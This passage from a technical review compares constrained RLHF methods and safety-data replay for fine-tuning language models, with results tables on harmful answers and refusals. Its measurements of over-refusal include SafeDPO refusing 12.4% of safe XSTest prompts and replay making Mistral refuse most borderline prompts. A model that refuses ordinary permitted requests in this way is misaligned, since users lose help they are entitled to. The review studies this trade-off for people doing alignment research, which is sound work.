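Most later work on constraints trains on labels of the same kind. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public source, a dataset of 44,600 prompts and 265,000 answers. Each answer is labelled for safety across 19 categories of harm, and unsafe answers also have one of three severity levels. Minor harm (13.5% of unsafe answers) is short-lived and needs no outside help, moderate harm (72.5%) usually breaks the law or seriously injures an individual, and severe harm (14%) affects whole groups for a long time.

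The dataset also contains 166,800 comparisons. Some rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and others give one overall preference, so researchers can compare the two labelling methods. People and AI models labelled the data together, and Ji and colleagues found this process more consistent than their earlier human-only one.

Language models wrote 78% of the prompts, separately for each category of harm. A developer who trains on this data alone will therefore teach the model a lot about sensitive requests and little about everyday ones. Three small Llama-based models, fine-tuned only on Alpaca's instructions, wrote the answers. The severity levels help in constrained training because a cost model that learned only "safe" and "unsafe" would count a rude joke and a plan for mass harm equally.

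### Oscillation

The weight and the model can also oscillate. If the model is too harmful, $\lambda$ rises until the model becomes too cautious, then falls until the model becomes too harmful again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains this with a simple problem in which one player changes $u$ to raise the product $uv$ and the other changes $v$ to lower it. The solution is $u=v=0$, but if both players move at once with step size $\alpha$, their distance from it grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ every step. With $\alpha=0.1$, the distance grows by only about 0.5% per step, but after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times what it was at the start.

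The average of all the steps can still be close to the solution, but a developer releases the last model, not the average. The KL penalty makes optimising the model easier, but the objective is still linear in $\lambda$, so the usual guarantees for the last step don't apply.

Li and colleagues propose updating the model and the weights twice in each step. The first update predicts where both will go next, and the second uses that prediction to make the actual change, which damps the circling. They prove that the last model converges to the best solution if training can produce any set of answer probabilities. For a real neural network, they prove that it gets close to the best solution, with an error that depends on how well the network can represent that solution and how accurately training estimates the gradients. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from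 Human Feedback* (2026) also proves convergence, for methods that need no reward model and cover conversations of varying length.

Even a stable run can exceed the limit before meeting it. In the three-answer example, the average cost is still slightly above 0.25 after four updates. This matters if people have to read the answers to judge them. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every model run during training to meet the limits, including the slightly altered models used to collect feedback.

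### Limits on every answer

Dai and colleagues first set a limit on the harm score of every answer, then replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the stricter version. Under an average limit, safe answers can offset harmful ones, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls "safety compensation". If one answer scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though half its answers are unsafe.

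Their method, RePO, replaces the cost $c$ with $\max(c,0)$, so a very safe answer can no longer offset a harmful one. This also removes a reason for excessive caution. Under the ordinary limit, making a safe answer even safer lowers the average cost, but when an answer is already safe, RePO trains only for helpfulness. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two starting models. The cost model graded answers to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, and GPT-4 graded answers to a mostly different set of prompts.

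| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO did better on both goals. The clearest evidence against average limits is the model in the third row, whose average cost was almost 7 points below zero even though the same cost model rated 23% of its answers unsafe. However, RePO's $\lambda$ can only rise, up to a cap that the developer sets. If $\lambda$ reaches the cap, the developer has in effect chosen a weight by hand again.

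*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) enforces the strict limit without reinforcement learning. If every unsafe answer has a reward of minus infinity, the usual formula gives those answers zero probability and divides all the probability among the safe ones. In the three-answer example, a limit of 0.25 on the harm of each answer rules out full help. The model would refuse 27% of the time and help in part 73% of the time, with an average reward of 0.73. Limiting average harm to 0.25 instead gives a slightly higher average reward, 0.81, but the model still gives the most harmful answer 15% of the time.

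SafeDPO gets this effect by editing the comparisons before DPO:

- If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two change places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

The method needs only helpfulness comparisons and a safety label for each answer. An optional margin widens the gap between safe and unsafe answers. The margin doesn't change the ideal solution, because the gap there is already infinite. In a real training run, however, a margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

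Under the third rule, the model learns nothing from a pair if both answers to a dangerous prompt are unsafe, so the developer has to make sure that the hardest prompts have at least one safe answer.

Kim and colleagues trained on about 27,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. On 100 test questions with two answers each, five people rated Safe RLHF at 0.932 for safety and 0.497 for helpfulness, SafeDPO at 0.943 and 0.499, and the SFT model at 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness. GPT-4 instead rated SafeDPO the most helpful, probably because it gave credit for safety when grading helpfulness.

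They also ran XSTest with GPT-5.1 as the grader, counting partial refusals as refusals. SACPO, another method in the table, applies DPO to one goal and then the other.

| Training | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts answered safely |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

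Compared with Safe RLHF, SafeDPO gave 31 fewer harmful answers to the 200 unsafe prompts and refused 23 more of the 250 safe ones. Many developers would accept this large trade, but the table doesn't show whether SafeDPO shifts the front or only moves along it, because Safe RLHF with a stricter limit might have reached a similar point. The SACPO model came from its developers, so differences in its training may also have affected its scores.

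Removing pairs in which the preferred answer was unsafe, without swapping any, was much less effective, and the resulting model answered only 26.5% of the unsafe prompts safely. Swapped pairs train the model to avoid unsafe answers, whereas deleting the pairs only removes the bad preference.

### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the average limit but stop adjusting $\lambda$. They maximise

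$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c]-d\big),$$

with the usual KL penalty. The penalty applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit. In the three-answer example, any $\lambda$ above 2.83 gives the same model, with an average cost of exactly 0.25. A $\lambda$ of 2 is too weak and gives a cost of 0.36, as it would in an ordinary weighted reward. The developer therefore needs a weight that is large enough, which is easier than finding one that is exactly right.

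Their theorem guarantees that if rewards run from 0 to $R_{\max}$, a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the best model's average cost within $\epsilon$ of the limit. With rewards up to 2 and $\epsilon=0.01$, that weight is 200, about 70 times what the example needs. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight and report that it is enough. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best solution, and it covers only the average cost.

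They also criticise Safe RLHF's cost model. Six answers to one prompt give 15 comparisons but only six safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's score above zero because the other answers are even safer. They found that the model also reacted to alarming words, giving an unsafe score of 0.70 to a refusal that called the user's plan "dangerous and unethical". Training against such a model would penalise refusals that explain why a request is harmful.

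Their replacement is a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, which agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. Human raters preferred the resulting model's answers to those of existing methods about 60% of the time for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison changes the cost model and the penalty together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a safety classifier's scores as the cost and found that they improved harmlessness much less than their own cost model did. The replacement classifier also treats any answer with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intent, which could make a model refuse dual-use requests.

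### A limit with a statistical guarantee

A model can meet the limit on its training prompts by luck. HC-RLHF, from Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, sets some prompts aside for a final test. During training, it adds a safety margin to the measured cost, based on how much costs vary between answers. The finished model then answers the $n$ held-out prompts. With $\bar{c}$ for its average cost there and $s$ for the standard deviation, the model passes if

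$$\bar{c} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \le d,$$

where $t$ is about 1.65 for 95% confidence. If it fails, the method returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 4. With 1,000 prompts, the left side is 0.01 and the model narrowly fails. With 2,000 prompts, it is −0.05 and the model passes. A model whose true average is over the limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a developer who keeps retraining and testing on the same prompts until a model passes will eventually pass such a model by luck.

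Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They report that it returned safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods. But they left out the terms that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF's cost model. Their test can therefore give high confidence that the average score is below a threshold without showing that the answers are safe.

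The held-out test doesn't need constrained training. A developer could apply it to any finished model, including one from a ratio scan, and use human labels instead of a cost model. If people find no harmful answers to 300 new harmful prompts, the true rate of harmful answers is below 1% with 95% confidence.

None of this addresses rare but severe harm. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of harm scores with that of the starting model, and can give the worst answers extra weight. They report better harmlessness than Safe RLHF, including on a different set of harmful prompts, with competitive helpfulness. Their constraint adds up the parts of the distribution where the new model is better, but doesn't subtract those where it is worse. A model could therefore meet the constraint by greatly improving typical answers even if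 a few answers became more dangerous, unless the developer puts nearly all the weight on the worst answers.

### The limit depends on the prompt mix

Whether a model meets a limit on average harm also depends on which prompts are included in the average. Suppose a harmful answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, so the average is the share of answers that are harmful, and the limit is 2%. A model gives 100 harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts, a rate of 10%. If the developer adds 4,000 ordinary prompts and none of them draws a harmful answer, the average falls to 100 in 5,000, or 2%. The model then meets the limit, although its answers to the original prompts haven't changed.

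Negative costs make this worse. On Safe RLHF's scale, one ordinary answer with a cost of −10 offsets two harmful answers with a cost of 5 each.

Training will then allow more harm because the limit is looser. In the three-answer example, a limit of 0.25 gave a weight of 2.83. If the developer adds one harmless, zero-cost prompt for each original prompt, the average cost on the originals can rise to 0.5. The weight falls to 1.17, and the model gives the most harmful answer 42% of the time instead of 15%. With two harmless prompts for each original, the weight falls to zero.

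Under an average limit, a developer who adds borderline prompts to reduce over-refusal also weakens the pressure against harmful answers, perhaps without noticing. Adding difficult harmful prompts strengthens it. Dai and colleagues changed their prompt mix every round, so their limit of −3 may not have been equally strict in the second and third rounds. A fixed weight avoids this problem in theory, because the ideal answer to one prompt doesn't depend on the others.

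The simplest remedy is to average the cost only over harmful prompts. A developer can also set separate limits for different kinds of harm, each with its own $\lambda$, so that good behaviour on insults can't offset bad behaviour on weapons. A limit on the refusal rate for borderline prompts would similarly control over-refusal. Each extra limit makes it more likely that no model can meet them all. The limit also predicts harm after release only if the prompt mix resembles real use. Chittepu and colleagues warn that even a carefully calibrated $\lambda$ may be wrong if users send different prompts.

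### A limit or a tuned mix

The main argument for a limit is that people can state it more easily than a weight. For example, "at most 1% of harmful prompts should get a harmful answer" is easy to understand and check. But most of these methods limit the average cost instead, and "average cost at most −3" is no clearer than a weight of 2.

Enforcing a clear limit also depends on an accurate cost model. On test data, the cost models from Safe RLHF's second and third rounds got the safe or unsafe label wrong for about 15% of answers. That error rate is too high to verify a 1% limit, and reinforcement learning will favour harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. People still need to check the finished model.

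A developer who has already trained several models can apply a limit without any new method. A limit of 5% harmful answers rules out C and D of the four invented models used earlier to explain the Pareto front, and B refuses fewer harmless requests than A, so the developer chooses B. This choice is based on measured behaviour, so the cost model's errors don't affect it. A tuned mix or weight is probably the better choice when there is a single harm limit and the model is small enough to train several times.

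Constrained training is more useful when each run takes a lot of compute, because it searches for the weight within one run. It also helps when there are several limits, because the number of weight combinations grows quickly. Trying five values for each of four weights, for example, takes 625 runs. It also suits a developer who retrains often, because $\lambda$ adjusts when the data or starting model changes, whereas a weight chosen earlier may no longer be suitable. For harms where even one bad answer is unacceptable, a limit on every answer, as in SafeDPO, is more appropriate than a limit on the average.

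It isn't yet clear how much a constraint improves on fixed weights. Dai and colleagues' scan of seven weights is the closest to a fair comparison, but they tested only one constrained method, used a coarse set of weights and didn't measure over-refusal. Chittepu and colleagues scanned weights more systematically, using them to choose the best of several sampled answers without further training. For Llama 3.2 3B, the limit corresponded to a weight of 0.6. Smaller weights exceeded the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The constraint therefore gave a good point on the same curve as the weights, as the theory predicts. In the same experiments, Safe RLHF had a better trade-off than SafeDPO.

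None of these studies compares constrained training with a well-tuned data mix. A fair test would use the same data and total computing time for both, running constrained training at several harm limits and data mixing at several shares of safety data. It would measure harmful answers and over-refusal on new prompts, with graders not used in training.

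## Keeping an aligned model safe during further fine-tuning

Many developers start with a model already trained to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tune it for their own task, such as mathematics. Even harmless task data can weaken the earlier safety training, so developers often replay some safety data by mixing it with the task data. They have to choose the replay share, the fraction of the mix that is safety data.

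### How harmless training weakens safety

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two chat models on three harmless tasks (writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions), one after another, in all six possible orders. On average, the rate of harmful answers to 240 HarmBench prompts rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral 7B. Llama's rate after training on the science questions was 10.4% when they came first, but averaged 47.7% when they came last. A developer who tested each task separately would therefore have underestimated the damage.

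Llama's refusal rate on the borderline prompts in OR-Bench-Hard also fell from 72% to 12%, so the training removed some over-refusal along with the justified refusals.

The learning rate also affects how much safety a model loses during fine-tuning. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks. Raising the learning rate tenfold made all three much less safe on most tasks but usually improved task accuracy. A developer who tunes the learning rate for accuracy alone may therefore pick a less safe setting without noticing.

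### Replaying answers or probabilities

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then added the same 500 replay examples to each task's 5,000 examples, a replay share of 9.1%. The replay examples consisted of 350 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 150 borderline prompts paired with helpful answers. They trained one version on these written answers in the usual way. They trained another with distillation, which trains the model to keep giving each possible next token the same score as the starting model did. The table shows averages over three task orders.

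| Training | Mistral, harmful answers | Mistral, OR-Bench-Hard refused | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Replay, written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Replay, distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Replay, both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

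The written answers made Mistral far safer than it was at the start, but it then refused two-thirds of the borderline prompts. If we count every answer that wasn't harmful as a refusal, $d'$ rose from 1.07 to 1.90. The model therefore became better at telling harmful prompts from borderline ones, and much more likely to refuse both.

Distillation kept both models close to where they started, so it suits a developer who is happy with the starting model's balance. It can't correct a model like Mistral, which already gave harmful answers to half the prompts.

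The over-refusal did not show up in the task scores. Mistral's final coding score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, including training on the tasks alone.

In two further Mistral runs that used both kinds of replay, equal numbers of harmful and borderline prompts lowered refusals on OR-Bench-Hard by 11 and 15 points but raised harmful answers by 5.5 and 1.2 points. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always replayed 500 examples, so a smaller set might have protected Llama with less over-refusal.

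### GR-SAP and the replay ratio

Ideally, a developer would replay the data that made the model safe, but few companies release it. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) has the model write a substitute. The model generates requests on 38 sensitive topics and answers them. After filters remove duplicates and off-topic requests, a classifier flags the unsafe answers and the model replaces them with refusals. This takes about 13 minutes on one GPU.

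The experiments compared GR-SAP with two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, by fine-tuning four chat models on five tasks with a replay share of 10%. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers on four sets of prompts.

| Replay data | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| GR-SAP | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |
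| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |

OLMo 2's developers did release its safety data, and replaying it gave 0.60%, about the same as GR-SAP. Task accuracy usually changed by less than a point, but Mistral lost 9 points on one task, where its results varied widely between runs.

Replaying Llama 3's own answers without correction gave a harmful answer rate of 5.9%, hardly better than no replay. Removing the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 5.0%, and replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.6%. For this model, GR-SAP therefore worked mainly by teaching refusals that the original safety training had missed. Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which was severe in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment at a similar replay share.

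They also varied the share of replayed data from 0% to 30% on two models. After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OLMo 2's harmful answer rate on WildJailbreak was 2.94% without replay and 1.67% with a 10% share. Llama 3's rate was 22.9% without replay, 0.86% at 10%, and 8.07% at about 30%. In most of the other tests, the rate also fell at first and then rose as the share increased.

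Fang and colleagues suggest that large amounts of generated data add noise, which blurs the model's line between safe and unsafe requests. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the content of the replay data may also have changed as its share grew. They aimed for equal numbers of corrected refusals and already safe answers when there were enough corrected refusals. Unsafe answers typically made up less than 10% of the generated data, so the corrected refusals may have run out.

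The GSM8K runs always used 7,168 examples. Splitting the replay data evenly takes about 358 corrected refusals when replay makes up 10% of the examples and 1,075 when it makes up 30%. If only 400 were available for Llama 3, they would have fallen from half of the replay data to 19%. The rest would have been the model's own answers, probably including detailed replies to sensitive requests, and these could have weakened the effect of the refusals. Repeating the scan with corrected refusals as a fixed proportion of the replay data would test this explanation.

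The larger replay share also left fewer mathematics examples, but that is unlikely to explain the rise, because less training on the task should damage safety less.

### Choosing which examples to replay

Fine-tuning on BeaverTails made three of the four models in this comparison much less safe, even though Fang and colleagues had removed the answers labelled unsafe. One likely reason is that an answer labelled "safe" isn't always a refusal. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the model refused to explain how to slip an insect into someone's food, but the BeaverTails answer went along with the request. Training on such examples can teach an aligned model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

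Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which behaviour in safety examples protects a model best. They sorted Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. They then added 50 examples of one type at a time, and refusals of harmful requests reduced harm most. Their behaviour-aware sampling therefore selects these refusals across different kinds of harm.

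They added the selected safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and scored the model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). The average score was 2.37 without safety data and 1.39 with their best selection of 100 examples, a reduction of 41%. The abstract gives the added data as 0.05%, but 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000.

The 41% figure is also the best of several results. The same method scored slightly worse with 150 examples, at 1.44. Choosing 100 refusals at random, but equally from each kind of harm, averaged 1.59 over repeated runs, while choosing 100 safety examples entirely at random gave 1.84. With 1,000 examples, careful selection made little difference (0.53 against 0.57), and over-refusal on XSTest had risen.

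The main tests used Llama 2 7B, apparently without its chat training. A smaller test on the aligned version of Llama 3 gave a score of 0.70 with 100 balanced refusals and 0.83 with 100 random examples, so the advantage seems to carry over to an aligned model.

DataRx also considers what the model already does. It compares the model's internal activations for an answer with its average activations for 100 refusals and for 100 harmful answers. The refusal score $R$ is higher when the activations are closer to the refusals. Each safety example then gets the score

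$$R(x, y_{\text{dataset}}) - R(x, y_{\text{model}}),$$

where $y_{\text{dataset}}$ is the answer in the safety data and $y_{\text{model}}$ is the model's own answer to the same prompt. The score is highest when the dataset's answer clearly refuses and the model's doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues added one safety example per 100 task examples. The table shows the rate of harmful answers, averaged over seven tasks and three sets of harmful prompts. "Balanced refusals" is one of Pham and colleagues' methods.

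| Safety data | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Selecting refusals undid most of the damage from BeaverTails on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and DataRx made both models safer than they were with no safety data. But random examples from Aegis protected Llama 3 and Mistral better than the best selection from BeaverTails, so the choice of dataset can matter more than the selection method.

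A simpler experiment supports the idea behind DataRx. Zhang and colleagues divided harmful prompts from Aegis into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and paired all of them with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the prompts the model had answered unsafely led to fewer harmful answers in all three models. This is consistent with GR-SAP, where corrected refusals had a large effect.

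Replay reduced harmful answers much more after some tasks than others. Replaying random Aegis examples cut Llama 3's harmful answer rate from 16.5% to 1.8% after training on a two-choice word task, but only from 28.5% to 21.8% after training on code. Answer length may be part of the reason, since one refusal per 100 examples is a much larger share of the tokens when the task answers are single letters than when they are programs. But length can't be the whole explanation, because random BeaverTails examples still did great damage on the coding task.

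Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data in GSM8K training and measured over-refusal on XSTest. Safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. More BeaverTails data made the models less safe, while a little Aegis data sharply reduced harmful answers. Larger amounts of Aegis data sometimes made harmful answers more common again, which the researchers attribute to overfitting on a narrow range of risks. But when DataRx picks the examples, a larger set also includes lower-ranked ones, so the quality of the data may have changed along with the amount, as with GR-SAP.

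### A theory of what replay can preserve

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies training that minimises the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the loss on the replay data. A replay share of $r$ corresponds to $\lambda = r/(1-r)$, which is 0.11 at 10% and 0.43 at 30%.

They define the safety gap as the difference between the trained model's loss on the original safety data and the lowest possible loss. Their proof gives the bound

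$$G_{\text{safety}} \le \frac{2C}{\lambda} + 2C\,\delta_{\text{prompts}} + 2C\,\delta_{\text{answers}} + K.$$

Here $\delta_{\text{prompts}}$ and $\delta_{\text{answers}}$ measure how far the prompts and answers in the replay data differ from those in the original safety data, $K$ is the average KL divergence between the original and replayed answers, and $C$ limits the size of the log-probabilities. Raising $\lambda$ shrinks only the first term, so if the replay data differs from the original safety data, the other terms remain no matter how much replay data the developer uses.

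Similarity between the safety data and the task data appears in a second bound, on the loss of task performance:

$$G_{\text{task}} \le \lambda \sum_{x \text{ in both}} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\hat{\mu}(x)\,\|\,\mu_{\text{task}}(x)\big].$$

The sum covers prompts that appear in both datasets. $\hat{D}(x)$ is the prompt's share of the replay data, and the divergence measures how much the replayed answers $\hat{\mu}$ differ from the task answers $\mu_{\text{task}}$. Suppose a security company's replay data contains refusals to questions that are answered in its task data. The company can protect task performance by lowering $\lambda$, but that weakens the safety guarantee. Overlap with the task data therefore limits safety only indirectly, through the choice of $\lambda$.

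The proofs assume that the model can reproduce all the answer distributions, that no answer has a probability too close to zero, and that training finds the best solution. Under the last assumption, the starting model makes no difference, so the bounds are the same for a model with no earlier safety training, but in a short fine-tuning run the starting model matters a lot. The second bound also counts only identical prompts, while a real model applies what it learns to similar ones.

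The safety bound falls steadily as $\lambda$ rises, so it doesn't predict the U shape in GR-SAP. It doesn't rule one out either, because the actual gap can rise while staying below the bound.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B, using Orca, a general instruction dataset with answers written by GPT-4, in place of the original safety data. Replaying a different set of prompts preserved performance on Orca better with GPT-4's answers than with an older model's. Task performance suffered least on code, which overlapped little with Orca. These results support the role of similarity, but the experiments measured loss on general instructions, not whether the model gave harmful answers.

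### Choosing a replay share

The developer should first measure how often the starting model gives harmful answers, how often it refuses borderline and ordinary prompts, and how accurate it is on the task. The developer should then train on the task data alone, at the intended learning rate, and repeat the tests. If safety hasn't fallen, replay may be unnecessary. A developer who trains on several tasks in sequence also needs to test the model after the last one.

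If safety has fallen, a replay share of 1% is a sensible start, followed by 5% and 10%. With 7,000 task examples, that means adding about 70, 370 and 780 replay examples. Each set should have the same proportions of refusals and borderline prompts, so that only the amount of replay changes. Before training, someone should read a sample of the answers to check that those meant to refuse do so.

The best choice is usually the smallest share of safety data that returns the rate of harmful answers to its level before fine-tuning without increasing over-refusal. If every share that restores safety also causes too much over-refusal, the developer can replay more borderline prompts or try distillation.

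Models should also be compared at similar task accuracy, because a model may stay safe only because it learned less of the task. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that SafeLoRA, which restricts how fine-tuning changes the weights, made Llama models safer on all four tasks tested but consistently less accurate.

As in any ratio scan, the developer should repeat the chosen run with new random seeds. When Fang and colleagues replayed Aegis data while fine-tuning Llama 3 on GSM8K, the harmful answer rate averaged 6.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.
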